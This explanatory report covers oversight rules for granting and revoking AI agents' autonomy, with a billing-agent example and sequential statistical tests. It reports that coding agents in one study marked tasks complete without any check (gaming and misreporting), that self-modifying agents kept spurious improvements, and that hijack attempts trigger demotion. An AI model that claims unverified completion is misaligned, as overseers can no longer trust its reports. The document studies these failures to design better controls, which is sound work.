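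Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, compared a weighted score with a rule that blocks an action if any warning signal appears, using 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes a change to a file. The score, taken from an example in a software vendor's documentation, gives three warning signals weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocks an action if the total reaches 0.6. No single signal can reach 0.6, so the score let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked, while the rule let through none of them.

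The problem was the threshold. Zabolotnii proves that for yes-or-no signals that each sometimes appear alone, the two rules make identical decisions exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single warning then triggers a refusal, so the score is safe but works as a list of separate conditions.

Separate conditions don't help with dangers that nobody is checking for. When another company's model wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks, both rules let through the same 35 of 79 harmful changes. Strict conditions also have drawbacks. For example, a rule that blocks every refund when a monitoring system is down will leave customers waiting for their money. The billing company should make the limit on database losses a separate condition, but it can include ordinary errors in a cost comparison.

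The company can also set permissions separately instead of ranking them on a single scale. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes an agent's authority as separate limits on actions, resources, amounts and approvals. The company could let the agent issue refunds of up to $50 on its own without deciding whether that is more or less autonomy than letting it correct any charge.

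### How agents gain and lose autonomy

Several recent designs set rules for moving an agent between levels. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) tracks each skill separately and counts how often people correct the agent's work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) grades authority from 0 to 4, and *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) concerns agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed routines.

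| Design | More autonomy | Less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Few corrections, and fewer than three review periods earlier; a person must also agree | Automatic if corrections become too frequent or the inputs too unfamiliar |
| AWS | Score stays above the threshold for 50 actions, with a margin of 5 points | Immediate if safety falls below its minimum or someone tries to hijack the agent |
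| *Incentive-Responsive Agents* | Verified performance over a minimum number of review cycles | Automatic after a verified incident or a lasting fall in reputation |
| *Making Agents More Consistent* | A person authorises each step | Needs no authorisation |

All four make autonomy harder to gain than to lose. This is sensible when an incident does much more harm than a period of unnecessary review. But Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of answers to 40 to 60 prompts, and AWS gives no results, so neither shows that its promotion rules reduce harm.

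A window of 50 actions is far too short for rare errors, because an agent that attempts harmful actions at ten times the billing agent's rate would still have a 47% chance of attempting none in 50. Weber and Taneja also require the correction rate to have fallen, but it can't fall for an agent that needed no corrections to begin with. They recognise that few corrections may just mean the reviewer is tired, and recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

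An agent's own reports are not a good basis for promotion. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real sessions with coding agents. Of the to-do items that agents marked as complete after editing code, 57.8% had no test or other check between the edit and the claim.

Demoting an agent after a single incident is right for severe harm but too strict for double charges. At the estimated rate, the billing agent would make about one harmful charge correction a month without approval, so it would soon lose its autonomy even if it performed as expected. The company could instead require approval again if charge corrections cause four or more incidents in a month. If the rate stays at one a month, chance alone will trigger this rule in 2% of months. If the rate rises to break-even, about 6.4 a month, there is an 88% chance that the first month at that rate will trigger the rule.

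Once approval ends, though, the company can no longer count rejected actions and must rely on complaints, which may arrive weeks late. Demotion must also apply to actions already in progress. In an example from Shajari, a trading agent's order is waiting in a queue when the agent's limit falls, and the system should reject the order rather than honor the old permission. The same applies to a queued refund.

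### Why repeated checking misleads, and how to correct it

Suppose the company will let the agent issue refunds alone once the company has shown that the agent's rate of harmful attempts is below break-even. A run of about 1,120 refunds without a harmful attempt would show this with 95% confidence, if the company chose the run in advance. The evidence is much weaker if the company checks after every refund and releases the agent as soon as the last 1,120 were clean. An agent exactly at the break-even rate has a 5% chance of passing on any given run, but nearly a 90% chance of passing at some point within a year. Any rule that waits for one clean run has this weakness, including the AWS rule.

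Statisticians know the problem from online experiments, where people watch the results and stop when they like them. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable under such monitoring. In an example in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), a test with a nominal error rate of 10% was wrong 70% of the time after 500 observations. Even a dozen checks can have a large effect. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) simulated a rule for deciding when to replace a robot controller with a new one, in a case where the new one was no better. Checking after every 100 trials, up to 1,200, raised the rate of mistaken replacements from 5% to 16%.

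A sequential test allows for continuous checking. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the agent is unsafe. The company starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the harmful-attempt rate is p₁, say 1 per 1,000, against the claim that it is at least p₀, the break-even rate of 2.67 per 1,000. After each refund, it multiplies the stake by

- (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), or about 1.0017, if the attempt was harmless;
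- p₁/p₀, or 0.375, if it was harmful.

If the agent is unsafe, each bet loses money or breaks even on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to 5%, however often the company checks it. The company can therefore release refunds as soon as the stake reaches 20.

After the first month's 1,200 refunds, with two rejections, the stake is 1.04, which is almost no evidence. With no harmful attempts, the stake would reach 20 after about 1,800 refunds. A single check at a time chosen in advance would need only 1,120, but this test lets the company look at any time. An agent with a true rate of 1 per 1,000 would need about 4,400 refunds on average to reach 20, or between three and four months. If the rate is only just below break-even, the test could take years, but the company would lose little by waiting because the two options cost nearly the same.

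The correction worked in Yu's simulations. Two sequential tests led to false promotions in 0.3% and 0.7% of runs, and detected a real improvement of 8 percentage points in 61% and 86%. Similar tests can also help with updates, as *PACE* (2026) shows for agents that modify themselves. When the agents kept every change that seemed to improve their results, 33% to 53% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. With a sequential test, they accepted no false improvements and still kept the one change that helped.

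A company that tests several action types has more chances to release one wrongly, so *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) divides the permitted error among the types. If the billing company tests three types and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly releasing any of them, each stake must reach 60 instead of 20. The company can also set each threshold according to the possible harm. At the top of the interval for refunds, releasing them would waste about $800 a month. A threshold of 5, which allows a 20% chance of error, might therefore be enough for refunds but far too low for payment details.

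This kind of sequential test doesn't need tasks to be independent, as Bhardwaj and colleagues note for their version. But it tests the claim that every refund carries at least the break-even risk, given everything that has happened so far. An agent's results can disprove that claim during an easy month, and the agent can still be dangerous when prices change. Yu found a related limit when comparing two systems: the rate of false promotions rose to between 12% and 51% if conditions affected only one of them. A stake built up on one model version also can't count in full for the next.

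In the version by Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent that has passed the test also keeps its certificate even if it fails repeatedly afterwards, so the company still needs its demotion rule. Checking the limit of four incidents every month creates about a 20% chance of a false alarm within a year. That is acceptable because a false alarm costs only about $1,000 for a month of unnecessary review. For the database, a single failed restore, or a single discovery that the agent could reach the backups, should be enough to suspend its access until someone has fixed the fault.
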